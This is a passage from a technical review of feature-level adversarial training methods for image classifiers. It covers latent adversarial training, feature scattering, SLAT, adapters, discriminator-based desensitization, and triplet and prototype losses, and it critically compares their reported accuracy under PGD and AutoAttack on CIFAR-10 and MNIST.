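
Most methods that use penalties, pruning or suppression train on images attacked in the usual way, with pixel changes that raise the classification loss. Other methods change the attack itself. Some perturb the hidden values directly, while others perturb the image but choose the perturbation by its effect on the features. Their accuracy under AutoAttack ranges from about five points above that of PGD training to seven points below it. Attacking hidden layers can also greatly reduce the computation needed for training, though so far with some loss of robustness.

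With the network cut in two at a hidden layer, f(x) = g(h(x)), an ordinary attack changes the image before it reaches h. An attack on the hidden layer adds its perturbation δ after h:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon_h} L\big(g(h(x)+\delta),\, y\big)$$

If the hidden bound ε_h is large enough to cover every change that an image attack can cause at that layer, then a network that keeps its answer under every latent perturbation within the bound is also safe from every image attack, even if h is very sensitive. But a hidden layer often has many more values than the image has pixels, so most latent perturbations within the bound don't correspond to any image, and the network has to resist those too.

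### Borrowing gradients from the previous batch

Sankaranarayanan, Jain and colleagues (2018), in *Regularizing Deep Networks Using Efficient Layerwise Adversarial Training*, found a way to perturb hidden layers with almost no extra computation. Ordinary training already computes the gradient of the loss at every hidden layer. Their method stores the signs of these gradients and adds them, multiplied by a small step size, to the hidden values of the next batch. The network runs without perturbation at test time.

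Each image therefore gets a perturbation made for the image in the same position in the previous batch. On CIFAR-10, the two images belong to different classes about nine times out of ten, and Sankaranarayanan and colleagues expect the earlier image's gradient to push the features towards a wrong class.

Using a borrowed gradient to perturb only the pixels barely lowered a normally trained network's accuracy. Using it to perturb all the hidden layers lowered accuracy from 92.4% to 14.19% at the largest step size, compared with 33.85% for FGSM. The comparison favours the hidden perturbations because they act at many layers at once, but it shows that they can be harmful enough to train against.

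The main benefit was better accuracy on clean images. On CIFAR-10, a 56-layer residual network improved from 91.53% to 94.1%, and a VGG network from 92.1% to 92.65%. Most of the benefit came from perturbing the deeper layers. In a VGG network trained without data augmentation, perturbing only the earliest layers raised clean accuracy from 89.4% to 89.5%, while perturbing all layers raised it to 91.3%.

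An experiment with a two-layer network suggests why. FGSM training made the network's features less sensitive to changes in every direction. The layerwise method reduced sensitivity mainly in directions where it was already fairly low, so the network could still respond to the differences that matter most for classification.

Sankaranarayanan and colleagues tested robustness only with FGSM. Under the largest perturbation, the layerwise method had 68.37% accuracy, compared with 34.7% for normal training and 77.1% for FGSM training. Under the smallest, it had 87.95%, slightly higher than the 86.4% for FGSM training. Because catastrophic overfitting can produce a network that has high accuracy under FGSM but is easily fooled by PGD, we can't judge from these figures how robust any of the networks were.

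### Latent adversarial training

Kumari and colleagues took networks that PGD training had already made robust and fine-tuned them with two attacks on each batch, a method they call latent adversarial training.

It begins with an ordinary PGD attack on the images and computes the classification loss on the result. It then measures how far that attack moved the values at a chosen hidden layer m, and uses the answer to set the bound for a second attack:

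$$\epsilon_m \propto \operatorname{mean}_x \big\|h_m(x) - h_m(x^{adv})\big\|_\infty$$

The norm picks out the feature that moved most in each image, and the mean averages this largest movement over images. A second PGD attack starts from the clean hidden values and perturbs them within this bound. The network then trains on a mixture of the two losses:

$$J = \omega\, J_{image} + (1-\omega)\, J_{latent}$$

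The best setting on CIFAR-10 was ω = 0.2, so by this formula the latent loss counts four times as much as the image loss.

The bound on the latent attack is loose because it depends on the feature that the image attack moves most. For example, if an image attack moves a layer's four features by 0.1, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.8, and the constant of proportionality is 1, the latent attack can move all four by 0.8. If the output is the sum of the features, the image attack can change it by at most 1.2, but the latent attack can change it by 3.2. Part of the weakness that Kumari and colleagues found in hidden layers may therefore come from allowing the latent attack to make larger changes than any image attack can.

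Even so, training against this attack helped on CIFAR-10. These are the accuracies, in percent, after two passes of fine-tuning with a radius of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 0.3 on MNIST.

| Fine-tuning | CIFAR-10 clean | CIFAR-10 PGD, 100 steps | MNIST clean | MNIST PGD, 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 87.27 | 46.19 | 98.40 | 92.92 |
| With random feature noise | 87.31 | 46.41 | 98.28 | 92.16 |
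| With latent attack | 87.80 | 53.04 | 98.38 | 93.31 |

On CIFAR-10, training with the latent attack raised accuracy by almost seven points, while random noise at the same layer added almost nothing, so the direction of the perturbation matters. On MNIST, training with the latent attack classified 39 more of the 10,000 test images correctly than PGD fine-tuning did, a difference that could be chance.

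The table gives results for the best layer on each dataset, layer 11 on CIFAR-10 and layer 2 on MNIST. Choosing the best of several results tends to exaggerate a method's effect, but probably not by much here, because picking one of four layers at random at each training step gave 53.50% accuracy under PGD on CIFAR-10. The strength of the latent attack made a bigger difference. When Kumari and colleagues used FGSM instead of PGD at the hidden layer, accuracy under PGD was only 48.83%.

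The fine-tuned network also did better than the baseline against attacks that use no gradients and against adversarial examples made on another network. Most of the gain is probably real, since *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) reports 49.12% accuracy under AutoAttack for the fine-tuned network, compared with 44.04% for the original PGD-trained network of Mądry and colleagues.

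*Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* (Casper, Schulze and colleagues, 2024) also uses the name latent adversarial training for a method for language models. The method aims to protect a model against failures its developers have not found, without needing inputs that trigger them.

### Can an image attack reach the hidden weakness?

A weak hidden layer is dangerous only if an allowed change to the image can exploit it. Kumari and colleagues tested this with a two-stage attack. The first stage finds a perturbation of the hidden values that fools the rest of the network. The second looks for pixel changes within the usual radius that bring the hidden values as close as possible to the perturbed ones. The attack repeats both stages several times.

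On CIFAR-10, this attack left a PGD-trained network with 47.46% accuracy, almost the same as the 47.41% under ten-step PGD. On MNIST, it was slightly stronger than PGD, leaving 90.78% accuracy compared with 92.52%. Perturbing hidden values directly can do a lot of damage, but an attacker who can only change pixels seems unable to cause most of it. These results come from a single attack, however, and a better one might cause more.

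*Explaining Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks from Clustering Effect Perspective* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) studied a later attack called LAFEAT. LAFEAT changes the image, as PGD does, but its loss uses information from the intermediate layers as well as the output. On a PGD-trained ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10, it reduced accuracy to 37.05%, compared with 38.75% for 100-step PGD and 38.02% for AutoAttack. The gap between LAFEAT and AutoAttack was larger on WideResNet-28-10, where accuracy was 41.71% under LAFEAT and 44.24% under AutoAttack.

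To see what LAFEAT does inside the network, Jin and colleagues averaged the features of each class at every layer, then labelled each test image by the nearest class average. On clean images, the accuracy of this rule rises from layer to layer until it is close to the network's accuracy. Under PGD, the rule's accuracy also ends up close to the network's, because the attack has moved the features towards wrong classes.

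Under LAFEAT, the share of attacked images whose features are closest to the right class average stays well above the network's accuracy, so the network mislabels many images whose features are still closest to the right average. On average, LAFEAT also moved the features of the last convolutional layer less than PGD did, even though it fooled the network more often. This counts against any method that treats small feature movement as a sign of robustness.

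### Widening the search for training attacks

Jin and colleagues concluded that PGD training misses a class of perturbations that fool the network without moving its features much. They therefore changed the objective of the training attack to

$$\max_{r}\; L_{CE}(x+r, y) - \frac{\Lambda}{n}\sum_{l=1}^{n}\big\|h_l(x+r) - h_l(x)\big\|_2$$

Here r is the perturbation of the image, L_CE is the classification loss, and the sum runs over n layers in the last block of the network. The subtracted term steers the attack towards perturbations that barely change the features. Λ is a random number between zero and a fixed maximum. The attack is ordinary PGD when Λ is near zero and behaves more like LAFEAT when Λ is large. The training loss also has a term that pulls the attacked features of each class towards their average.

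The results on CIFAR-10 depend on the network. Accuracies are in percent.

| Network | Training | Clean | AutoAttack | LAFEAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | PGD | 81.32 | 38.02 | 37.05 |
| ResNet-18 | Widened search | 81.77 | 42.52 | 43.08 |
| WideResNet-28-10 | PGD | 83.52 | 44.24 | 41.71 |
| WideResNet-28-10 | Widened search | 84.22 | 44.10 | 43.75 |

A fair comparison uses the lower of each network's two accuracies under attack, because an attacker can choose the attack. The method raised this lower accuracy by 5.5 points on ResNet-18 and 2 points on WideResNet-28-10. Under AutoAttack alone, it made no real difference to the larger network.

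The gain on ResNet-18 is probably partly due to a weak baseline. Jin and colleagues used no data augmentation, and their PGD-trained ResNet-18 was less robust than comparable networks elsewhere, which reach about 42% to 47% accuracy under AutoAttack. They also used ten steps for their own training attack but seven for the baseline's. When they added their method to TRADES on ResNet-18, accuracy rose only from 43.38% to 43.69% under AutoAttack, though it rose from 42.02% to 45.35% under LAFEAT. With a million synthetic training images, the gain for TRADES was 0.1 points under AutoAttack and 1.3 points under LAFEAT.

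So the method is useful, but it mainly protects against the kind of attack it trains on. These comparisons also change the attack and the clustering term together, so it isn't clear how much the wider search contributes.

### Scattering a whole batch

*Defense Against Adversarial Attacks Using Feature Scattering-based Adversarial Training* (Zhang and Wang, 2019) introduces feature scattering, which perturbs a batch of images together without using their labels. The perturbations move the batch's features, as a group, as far as possible from the clean ones. PGD instead attacks each image separately and uses its label. Zhang and Wang argue that label-based attacks push every image towards the nearest decision boundary, which neglects other directions and makes label leaking more likely.

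The distance between the two groups comes from optimal transport, which asks for the cheapest way to match one collection of points with another:

$$D = \min_{T}\sum_{i,j} T_{ij}\,c_{ij}, \qquad c_{ij} = 1 - \cos(f_i, f'_j)$$

The vector f_i holds the features of clean image i, and f'_j holds those of attacked image j. Zhang and Wang use the inputs to the softmax, the final step that turns scores into probabilities, as the features. T_ij is the share of the matching that links clean image i to attacked image j. In a batch of n images, the shares for each clean image sum to 1/n, and so do those for each attacked image.

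Suppose two clean images have features (1, 0) and (0, 1), and an attack moves them towards each other, to (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6). The matching costs are then as follows.

| | Attacked image 1 | Attacked image 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Clean image 1 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Clean image 2 | 0.2 | 0.4 |

Matching each clean image with its own attacked version gives a weighted total of ½ × 0.4 + ½ × 0.4 = 0.4. Matching each with the other's attacked version gives 0.2, so D = 0.2.

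Now suppose the attack moves the features apart instead, to (0.6, −0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6). The cost of matching each image with its own attacked version is again 0.4, but the cost of matching it with the other image's attacked version is 1.8. The lowest-cost matching now pairs each image with its own attacked version, so D = 0.4. Each feature vector turns through the same angle in both cases, but the distance is twice as large when the features move away from the rest of the batch.

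If the two images are a cat and a truck and the attack makes them swap features completely, the classifier gets both wrong, but D is zero, so the most damaging attack counts as no change. In a larger batch, moving one image's features towards those of another class also tends to bring them closer to clean images of that class, which may lower D. Zhang and Wang's training attack is therefore likely to miss some of the perturbations that a real attacker would use.

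Training starts each image at a random point within the radius and takes one step of size ε to raise D. The network then learns to classify the perturbed images, this time using their labels. Zhang and Wang smoothed the labels heavily, giving wrong classes around half of the target probability. On CIFAR-10, with a WideResNet-28-10 and a radius of 8/255, they compared several ways of perturbing the images. The last column is for PGD with Carlini and Wagner's loss, and accuracies are in percent.

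| Training perturbation | Clean | PGD, 100 steps | Carlini–Wagner, 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 95.3 | 18.3 | 26.2 |
| One step using the label | 86.9 | 54.5 | 50.3 |
| Scattering, each image matched with itself | 87.4 | 56.0 | 50.6 |
| Scattering, all images matched equally | 90.0 | 54.7 | 51.4 |
| Scattering, optimal matching | 90.0 | 68.6 | 60.6 |

The paper's ordinary PGD-trained network had 85.7% clean accuracy and 44.8% accuracy under 100-step PGD. The network trained with scattering did nearly 24 points better under that attack, but about ten of those points came from the rest of the training recipe, because training with the ordinary label-based step and the same label smoothing and schedule already reached 54.5%.

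Optimal matching appears to account for most of the remainder, but that part is doubtful. Changing the attack's loss lowered the network's accuracy from 68.6% to 60.6% but barely changed the PGD-trained network's accuracy. Such a large drop suggests that PGD was missing adversarial examples. Croce and Hein later measured only 36.64% under AutoAttack, about seven points below the original PGD-trained network. Zhang and Wang did not test the method on MNIST.

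### Perturbing several layers in one step

Park and Lee use latent perturbations to save time. When FGSM computes the gradient for the pixels, it passes through every hidden layer on the way, so the hidden gradients are available for free. Their method, single-step latent adversarial training (SLAT), uses these gradients to perturb the image and two early hidden layers together:

$$\delta_k = \eta \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_{h_k} L\big)$$

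Here h_k denotes the values at layer k, where layer 0 is the image. The step size η is 8/255 everywhere. SLAT uses each image's own gradients, unlike the method of Sankaranarayanan and colleagues.

To a first approximation, a perturbation of this kind raises the loss by η times the sum of the gradient's absolute entries. If the gradient for three features is (0.5, −0.2, 0.1), the sum is 0.8, and with η = 8/255 the loss rises by about 0.025. Training on the perturbed values therefore works like a penalty on large gradients at each chosen layer. Park and Lee argue that smaller gradients keep the loss closer to linear, which FGSM needs to find good adversarial examples.

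The CIFAR-10 comparison of SLAT with other methods used WideResNet-28-10 and a perturbation radius of 8/255. The PGD test used 50 steps and ten restarts. Accuracies are in percent.

| Training | Clean | PGD | AutoAttack | Training time, minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 87.42 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 100.5 |
| SLAT | 85.91 | 47.06 | 44.62 | 104.6 |
| FGSM with GradAlign | 82.88 | 48.90 | 46.22 | 297.9 |
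| PGD, 7 steps | 84.86 | 51.63 | 48.65 | 383.2 |

SLAT took about as long as FGSM training but avoided catastrophic overfitting. Compared with PGD training, it took about a quarter of the time and had slightly better clean accuracy, but its accuracy under AutoAttack was four points lower. SLAT is a reasonable choice for someone without the compute for PGD training.

SLAT can fail completely if the wrong layers are perturbed. Accuracy under both attacks was 0.00% when the hidden perturbations were applied at two later points in the network instead of two early ones. Using all four points gave 43.58% accuracy under AutoAttack and lowered clean accuracy to 81.41%. Perturbing a late layer directly makes only the part of the network after it more linear, so the earlier layers may still make the loss too nonlinear for FGSM to work.

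Kumari and colleagues, by contrast, got their best CIFAR-10 result by attacking a fairly deep layer, probably because they started from a robust network and kept attacking the images with PGD, so the early layers already had some protection.

SLAT has the same loophole that Goodfellow and colleagues ran into in 2014. A network can enlarge its features until a perturbation of fixed size hardly matters, which also shrinks the gradients with respect to those features. Park and Lee found smaller gradients at the perturbed hidden layers after training, and larger features could explain some of that decrease. But the gradients with respect to the pixels were smaller too, and the network can't rescale the pixels.

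### Training a small adapter in feature space

In *Robustness Feature Adapter for Efficient Adversarial Training*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2025) save more time by leaving most of the network unchanged. They insert an adapter, a small module, between the layers of an already trained network. In the faster of their two versions, they train only the adapter's weights.

In each training step, PGD perturbs the features at a layer before the adapter. The adapter then splits both the clean and the perturbed features into two parts, one meant to be robust and the other fragile. Separate classifiers train the robust part to predict the correct label, and the fragile part of the perturbed features to predict the network's wrong answer. Another loss pulls the robust part of the perturbed features towards that of the clean features and away from the fragile parts. After training, the network keeps only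 the robust branch.

On CIFAR-10 with WideResNet-28-10, PGD training took 1.862 seconds per batch. Training only the adapter while still attacking the images took 1.187 seconds. Attacking the third layer tested instead of the images cut this to 0.444 seconds, because each PGD step no longer had to pass through the earlier layers.

Robustness depends mostly on the network that receives the adapter. These are the accuracies, in percent, when the attacker has access to everything, including the adapter.

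| Original network | Adapter | Clean | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal training | No | 95.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Normal training | Yes | 93.8 | 5.3 | 2.5 |
| PGD training | No | 85.7 | 56.0 | 48.4 |
| PGD training | Yes | 84.1 | 53.6 | 51.6 |
| Adversarial training with synthetic images | No | 92.9 | 74.7 | 67.9 |
| Adversarial training with synthetic images | Yes | 92.1 | 73.7 | 72.2 |

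An adapter gives a normally trained network almost no protection. On a robust network it raised accuracy under AutoAttack by three to four points, but that network first needed adversarial training to become robust. The figure of 0.444 seconds excludes the time that training takes, so the adapter is better understood as a fast addition to adversarial training than as a replacement for it.

The gains may also come partly from gradient masking. For the PGD-trained network, the adapter raised accuracy under Carlini and Wagner's ℓ2 attack from 7.5% to 53.8%. But an ℓ2 version of PGD reduced the same network's accuracy to 32.0%, so Carlini and Wagner's attack was missing many adversarial examples.

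Wu and colleagues also report accuracies above 90%, though only against attackers who can see the original network but not the adapter. When the adapter was trained on attacked images, accuracy was higher under PGD (97.9%) than on clean images (94.3%). The adapter has probably learned to recognise perturbations made against that network and use them as clues to the label, much as in label leaking. An attacker who obtains the adapter can avoid leaving these clues, and accuracy for the normally trained network then falls to the 2.5% in the table.

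## Does it help to align groups of features instead of single pairs?

A feature penalty usually compares the features of each image with those of its attacked version. Some methods compare groups instead, such as the features of all clean cat images with those of all attacked cat images, or the features of cats with those of trucks. Under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, the method with the strongest evidence gains two or three points over ordinary adversarial training. Adversarial feature desensitization, which relies most directly on matching groups, gained far more under PGD, but nearly all of that gain disappeared under AutoAttack.

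### Treating attacked images as a separate domain

A classifier trained on daytime photographs often does worse on photographs taken at night. Research on domain adaptation looks for features that work equally well on both kinds of data. Bashivan, Bayat and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Feature Desensitization*, treat clean images as one domain and attacked images as the other. They start from a known theorem about the error rates on two domains:

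$$e_{adv} \le e_{clean} + \tfrac{1}{2}d + c$$

Here d measures how different the clean and attacked features are as groups, and c is the combined error, over both groups, of the single classifier that handles the two together best. The distance d is

$$d = 2\max_{g}\big|P_{clean}[g=1] - P_{attacked}[g=1]\big|$$

where g is any yes-or-no test from an allowed family. In the theorem, each test marks the features on which two possible classifiers disagree. Bashivan and colleagues estimate the distance by training a discriminator, a small network that labels features as clean or attacked.

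If the discriminator recognises 90% of the clean features and 70% of the attacked ones, the estimated distance is 2 × (0.9 + 0.7 − 1) = 1.2. If the classifier's error on clean images is 14%, the bound on its error under attack is then 14% + 60% = 74%, plus c. If the discriminator does no better than chance, the distance is 0 and the bound falls to 14% plus c.

The method tries to bring about this second situation. It cuts the network just before the final linear layer, into a feature extractor F and a classifier. For each batch, PGD attacks the images, and training then makes three updates:

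1. The feature extractor and the classifier learn to label the clean images correctly.
2. The discriminator D learns to give clean features a high score and attacked features a low one.
3. The feature extractor learns to make the discriminator give attacked features a high score.

The losses for the second and third updates are

$$L_D = \operatorname{mean}\big[S(-D(F(x),y)) + S(D(F(x'),y))\big], \qquad L_F = \operatorname{mean}\big[S(-D(F(x'),y))\big]$$

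with S(t) = log(1 + eᵗ). If an attacked image's score rises from −2 to 1, its share of L_F falls from 2.13 to 0.31. Generative adversarial networks, which learn to produce realistic images, use the same kind of contest. A second version of the method uses Wasserstein losses, which work on the raw scores without S.

Unlike in ordinary adversarial training, the classification loss never includes the attacked images. They affect the network only through the discriminator.

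The discriminator also receives the true label y. Without it, an attack that gave every cat the features of a truck and every truck the features of a cat would leave the clean and attacked groups identical, so the distance between them would be 0 even though the classifier got every attacked image wrong. With the label, the discriminator compares attacked cats only with clean cats, so it can detect the swap. On MNIST, adding the label raised accuracy under PGD from 90.73% to 97.03%. A discriminator with one layer instead of three gave only 85.96%.

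### Why the bound is not a guarantee

Adversarial training minimises the loss on the examples that PGD finds, which is a lower bound on the worst-case loss. Bashivan and colleagues argue that their method minimises an upper bound, so its robustness should carry over better to new attacks, but their argument has several gaps.

The theorem compares clean images with the images that one particular attack produces. If the features of PGD images closely match those of clean images, the distance is small for PGD. Another attack may find perturbations that produce very different features. The distance for that attack is then larger, and it was not measured during training.

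The distance also depends on the best possible discriminator, but training estimates it with the current one, so the estimate can be too low and doesn't guarantee an upper bound. In the example above, a poorly trained discriminator might recognise only 60% of the clean features and 50% of the attacked ones. The estimate would then be 0.2 instead of 1.2, and the supposed bound would be 24% instead of 74%.

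Finally, c depends on the features, which change during training, so c can grow while the other two terms shrink. In the cat and truck example, any classifier that is right about a clean cat is wrong about an attacked truck. This makes c equal to 1, so the theorem still holds but allows an error of 100%.

Bashivan and colleagues acknowledge that they can't guarantee robustness to attacks they haven't tested, but they have some evidence that the estimate is useful beyond PGD. On CIFAR-10, a discriminator trained only on PGD at radius 0.031 gave distances that closely tracked the gap between error on clean and attacked images for other attacks and radii.

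### Results, with TRADES as the comparison

The most useful comparison is with TRADES, which *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (2019) introduced and which won the final round of the NeurIPS 2018 Adversarial Vision Challenge. TRADES splits the error under attack into two parts. If a network mislabels 15 of 100 clean images and an attack makes it mislabel another 35, its natural error is 15% and its boundary error is 35%. The loss has one term for each part. In the form given by *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020), the loss for one image is

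$$L(f(x), y) + \beta\, KL\big(p(x')\,\|\,p(x)\big)$$

where p(x) holds the network's class probabilities for the image and KL measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. If an attack changes the probabilities of two classes from 0.8 and 0.2 to 0.6 and 0.4, the KL term is about 0.10. The training attack uses PGD to make this term as large as possible. TRADES therefore compares single pairs, and only at the output.

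Bashivan and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 with each method, at radius 0.3 on MNIST and 0.031 on CIFAR-10, and got these accuracies, in percent.

| Training | MNIST clean | MNIST PGD | MNIST AutoAttack | CIFAR-10 clean | CIFAR-10 PGD | CIFAR-10 AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 99.35 | 95.66 | 89.99 | 85.92 | 40.07 | 36.14 |
| TRADES | 99.14 | 94.81 | 88.66 | 81.94 | 53.30 | 43.48 |
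| Desensitization | 99.24 | 95.72 | 88.79 | 86.82 | 44.35 | 34.46 |
| Desensitization, Wasserstein | 99.14 | 97.68 | 90.12 | 85.95 | 59.38 | 37.33 |

On CIFAR-10, the Wasserstein version was 6 points ahead of TRADES under PGD but 6 points behind it under AutoAttack. Its accuracy was 22 points lower under AutoAttack than under PGD, compared with drops of 10 points for TRADES and 4 for adversarial training. On MNIST, its lead over adversarial training under AutoAttack was 0.13 points, or 13 test images, and most of the experiments were run only once.

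A likely reason for the large drop is that the feature extractor trains only against features that PGD produces. It can satisfy the discriminator either by removing adversarial examples or by making them harder for PGD to find.

Even the small gain over adversarial training on CIFAR-10 is doubtful, because the baseline was weak. *Robust Proxy* (Lee and Ro, 2023) reports 47.0% accuracy under AutoAttack for a ResNet-18 trained with ordinary PGD at almost the same radius. This is nearly 10 points higher than the Wasserstein version.

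Bashivan and colleagues also averaged accuracy over a range of perturbation radii, giving each method a score from 0 to 1. On CIFAR-10, the Wasserstein version scored 0.56 against PGD, while TRADES scored 0.32. Against AutoAttack, they scored 0.24 and 0.25, respectively. The claim that the method resists a wide range of attacks therefore depends heavily on which attacks are included.

With groups of features aligned, the network's features moved much less under PGD, relative to their size, than those of the other networks on both MNIST and CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-10, 12 dimensions captured 99% of the variation in its features, compared with 75 for adversarial training and 70 for TRADES. Since CIFAR-10 has ten classes, this suggests that the network kept little information beyond the class of each image. It was still no more robust than TRADES under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10.

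Training took 31% longer than adversarial training and 4% longer than TRADES. The extra updates add little time because most of the training time is spent generating the attacks.

### Comparing the discriminator with a direct penalty

Does the discriminator do anything that a simple penalty couldn't? To find out, Bashivan and colleagues trained an MNIST network with the classification loss plus the average distance between clean and attacked features:

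$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_x \|F(x) - F(x')\|$$

This network reached only about 80% accuracy under attack, and its robustness carried over poorly to stronger attacks and other kinds of attack. They concluded that forcing features to be similar may not give the same robustness as a discriminator.

This result may not contradict the 91.71% that Li and colleagues reported for their 2018 penalty, because the two experiments used different attacks and penalties. Bashivan and colleagues used a radius of 0.3, whereas the PGD attack in the 2018 test started from the clean image and could change a pixel by at most 0.2. Their penalty uses the plain distance between feature vectors at one layer, while the 2018 penalty uses squared changes in normalised features at many layers. The classification losses also seem to differ. Bashivan and colleagues define theirs on clean images only, while Li and colleagues gave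 attacked images four times as much weight as clean ones.

The classification loss may explain most of the low score. Liu and JaJa also penalized the distance between features just before the final layer, at the same radius on MNIST, but they trained their network to classify the attacked images too. It reached 95.95%, although under a weak five-step attack. The 80% result is therefore fair evidence that a discriminator works better than a distance when the classifier never trains on attacked images, but it gives little evidence against feature penalties in general.

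### Separating classes is not the same as reducing movement

An attack succeeds when it moves an image's features across the boundary between two classes. A defence can reduce the movement, or it can put the classes further apart. Alfarra, Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Rethinking Clustering for Robustness*, derived a formula that contains both. Their classifier picks the class whose centre is nearest to the image's features. For an image that is nearest to the centre μ₁, with μ₂ the next nearest, no perturbation δ can change the answer if

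$$\|\delta\|_2 < \frac{\|h(x)-\mu_2\|^2 - \|h(x)-\mu_1\|^2}{2L_h\,\|\mu_2-\mu_1\|}$$

The numerator grows with the separation between the classes. L_h is the Lipschitz constant of the feature extractor, which limits how far a perturbation can move the features.

If a single feature has class centres at 0 and 10, an image's feature value is 2, and L_h = 6, the safe radius is (64 − 4)/(2 × 6 × 10) = 0.5. Halving L_h doubles the radius to 1. Moving the second centre to 20 instead, with L_h still at 6, raises the radius to 1.33, although an attack moves the feature as far as before.

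But separation helps only if movement doesn't grow with it. If the network doubles every feature, the centres are at 0 and 20, the image is at 4 and L_h is 12. The classes are twice as far apart, but the safe radius is still 0.5.

Alfarra and colleagues start from a normally trained ResNet-18 and train it to pull each image's features towards a centre of its own class and away from the centres of other classes. On CIFAR-10, this gave 47.76% accuracy under 100-step PGD at 8/255 without training on attacked images. Adding a one-step version of TRADES raised accuracy to 74.04%, which is suspiciously high for a small network. Accuracy fell to 66.52% when they attacked the clustering loss instead of the usual classification loss. Another attack might lower it further, and they claim robustness only to PGD.

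### Triplets

Mao, Zhong and colleagues (2019), in *Metric Learning for Adversarial Robustness*, found that PGD moves an image's features away from its true class and in among the clean images of the wrong class. They added a triplet loss at the next-to-last layer to counter this:

$$L_{trip} = \max\big(0,\; D(h(x'_a), h(x_p)) - D(h(x'_a), h(x_n)) + \alpha\big)$$

Here x′_a is an attacked image, x_p is a clean image from the same class and x_n is a clean image from another class. D is 1 minus the absolute value of the cosine of the angle between two feature vectors, and α is a small margin. The loss is zero once the attacked image is closer to x_p than to x_n by at least α. The clean image x_p is usually a different picture from the one under attack, so the loss compares the attacked image with its class rather than with its own clean version.

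Suppose an attacked cat has the features (0.8, 0.6), a clean cat has (1, 0) and a clean truck has (0.6, 0.8). The attacked cat is at a distance of 0.2 from the clean cat and 0.04 from the truck. With α = 0.03, the value used on CIFAR-10, the loss is 0.2 − 0.04 + 0.03 = 0.19. The network could reduce the loss by bringing the attacked cat closer to the clean one. It could also move the truck to (0, 1), where its distance from the attacked cat is 0.4. The loss would then be zero even though the attacked cat hadn't moved.

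The training loss also includes the classification loss on the attacked image and a small penalty on the length of the feature vectors. Mao and colleagues tested the method using PGD with 20 random restarts, with 100 steps at radius 0.3 on MNIST and 20 steps at radius 8/255 on CIFAR-10. Accuracies are in percent.

| Training | MNIST clean | MNIST PGD | CIFAR-10 clean | CIFAR-10 PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
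| PGD training | 99.24 | 93.87 | 87.14 | 45.21 |
| Logit pairing | 98.91 | 94.93 | 89.79 | 45.98 |
| Triplet loss | 99.52 | 96.79 | 86.21 | 50.03 |

Logit pairing compares each image only with its own attacked version, so the result somewhat favours groups over pairs. But accuracy depends heavily on the choice of x_n, the image from another class. The 50.03% on CIFAR-10 comes from choosing the one closest to the attacked image among 500 candidates. Choosing x_n at random gave 45.55%, hardly better than plain PGD training, and reduced clean accuracy to 81.02%. Most random images are already far enough away for the loss to be zero, so the network learns nothing from them.

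Mao and colleagues also measured how far attacked images were from the wrong class and from their own, relative to the average distance between clean images of one class. On MNIST, the distance from misclassified images to the wrong class rose from 1.308 with PGD training to 1.847 with the triplet loss. The distance from attacked images to their own class hardly changed, from 1.042 to 1.072. The network also became more robust, which is consistent with the gain coming from greater separation from the wrong class. But because these distances are relative, tighter classes would also raise both figures.

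On CIFAR-10, by contrast, the distance to the wrong class rose only from 1.053 to 1.093, while the distance to the images' own class fell from 1.342 to 1.191. The triplet loss seems to have worked more by keeping attacked images near their own class. The gain may also depend on the training setup, since Lee and Ro measured 47.0% under AutoAttack for both the triplet method and their plain PGD training.

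With a similar method, robustness depended on the attack used in training. Li, Yi and colleagues (2019), in *Improving the Robustness of Deep Neural Networks via Adversarial Training*, applied a triplet loss to the output of the last fully connected layer. Networks trained on FGSM and related gradient attacks had almost no robustness to Carlini and Wagner's attack, which searches for the smallest perturbation that causes a misclassification. But networks trained on Carlini and Wagner's attack also resisted the gradient attacks fairly well.

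### Prototypes

A triplet loss depends on which images happen to be in the batch. Mustafa, Khan and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Defense by Restricting the Hidden Space of Deep Neural Networks*, give each class a prototype instead, a learned centre w in the space of features. Their prototype conformity loss for an image with features f and class y is

$$L_{PC} = \|f - w_y\| - \frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{j\ne y}\big(\|f - w_j\| + \|w_y - w_j\|\big)$$

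where k is the number of classes. The first term pulls the features towards the right prototype. The others push the features and the right prototype away from all the other prototypes. The loss never compares a clean image with an attacked one.

Mustafa and colleagues justify their loss with a margin argument. If no allowed attack can move an image's features by more than λ, and the features of images from different classes are always more than 2λ apart, then no attack can make two classes overlap. This is correct, but the loss does nothing to keep λ small. Suppose two classes have prototypes 10 apart, and an image is 1 away from its own prototype and 9 away from the other. The loss is 1 − (9 + 10) = −18. Doubling every feature and prototype lowers the loss to −36 but also doubles λ, so the network is no safer.

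Without adversarial training, applying the loss at three depths of a 110-layer residual network gave 27.2% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under ten-step PGD at radius 0.03, compared with almost zero for a normally trained network. The later layers contributed most. Using the loss only at the last of these depths gave 13.56%, while using it only at the first layer of the network gave 0.01% and reduced clean accuracy to 74.30%.

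With PGD examples in training, accuracy was 91.89% on clean images and 46.7% under PGD. Including the prototype loss in the attack lowered accuracy only to 44.75%. However, the PGD test used ten steps of a tenth of the radius each, so a pixel starting at its clean value could reach the limit only if every step moved it in the same direction. Accuracy under FGSM, which takes a single step, was 74.9%. The 28-point drop from one step to ten suggests that more steps might have lowered accuracy further. The method later showed almost no robustness under AutoAttack.

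The MNIST results are weak even in the paper's own tests. At radius 0.3, the network trained with both the prototype loss and PGD had 39.8% accuracy under PGD, whereas Mądry and colleagues' earlier PGD-trained network had 93.2% under an attack with four times as many steps.

### Choosing a robust target

Triplets and prototypes both pull features towards targets that may be easy to attack. Lee and Ro try to build targets that are hard to attack, which they call robust proxies. They start from an adversarially trained network and divide the channels of its last convolutional layer into robust and fragile ones, according to how much noise each can tolerate before the prediction gets worse.

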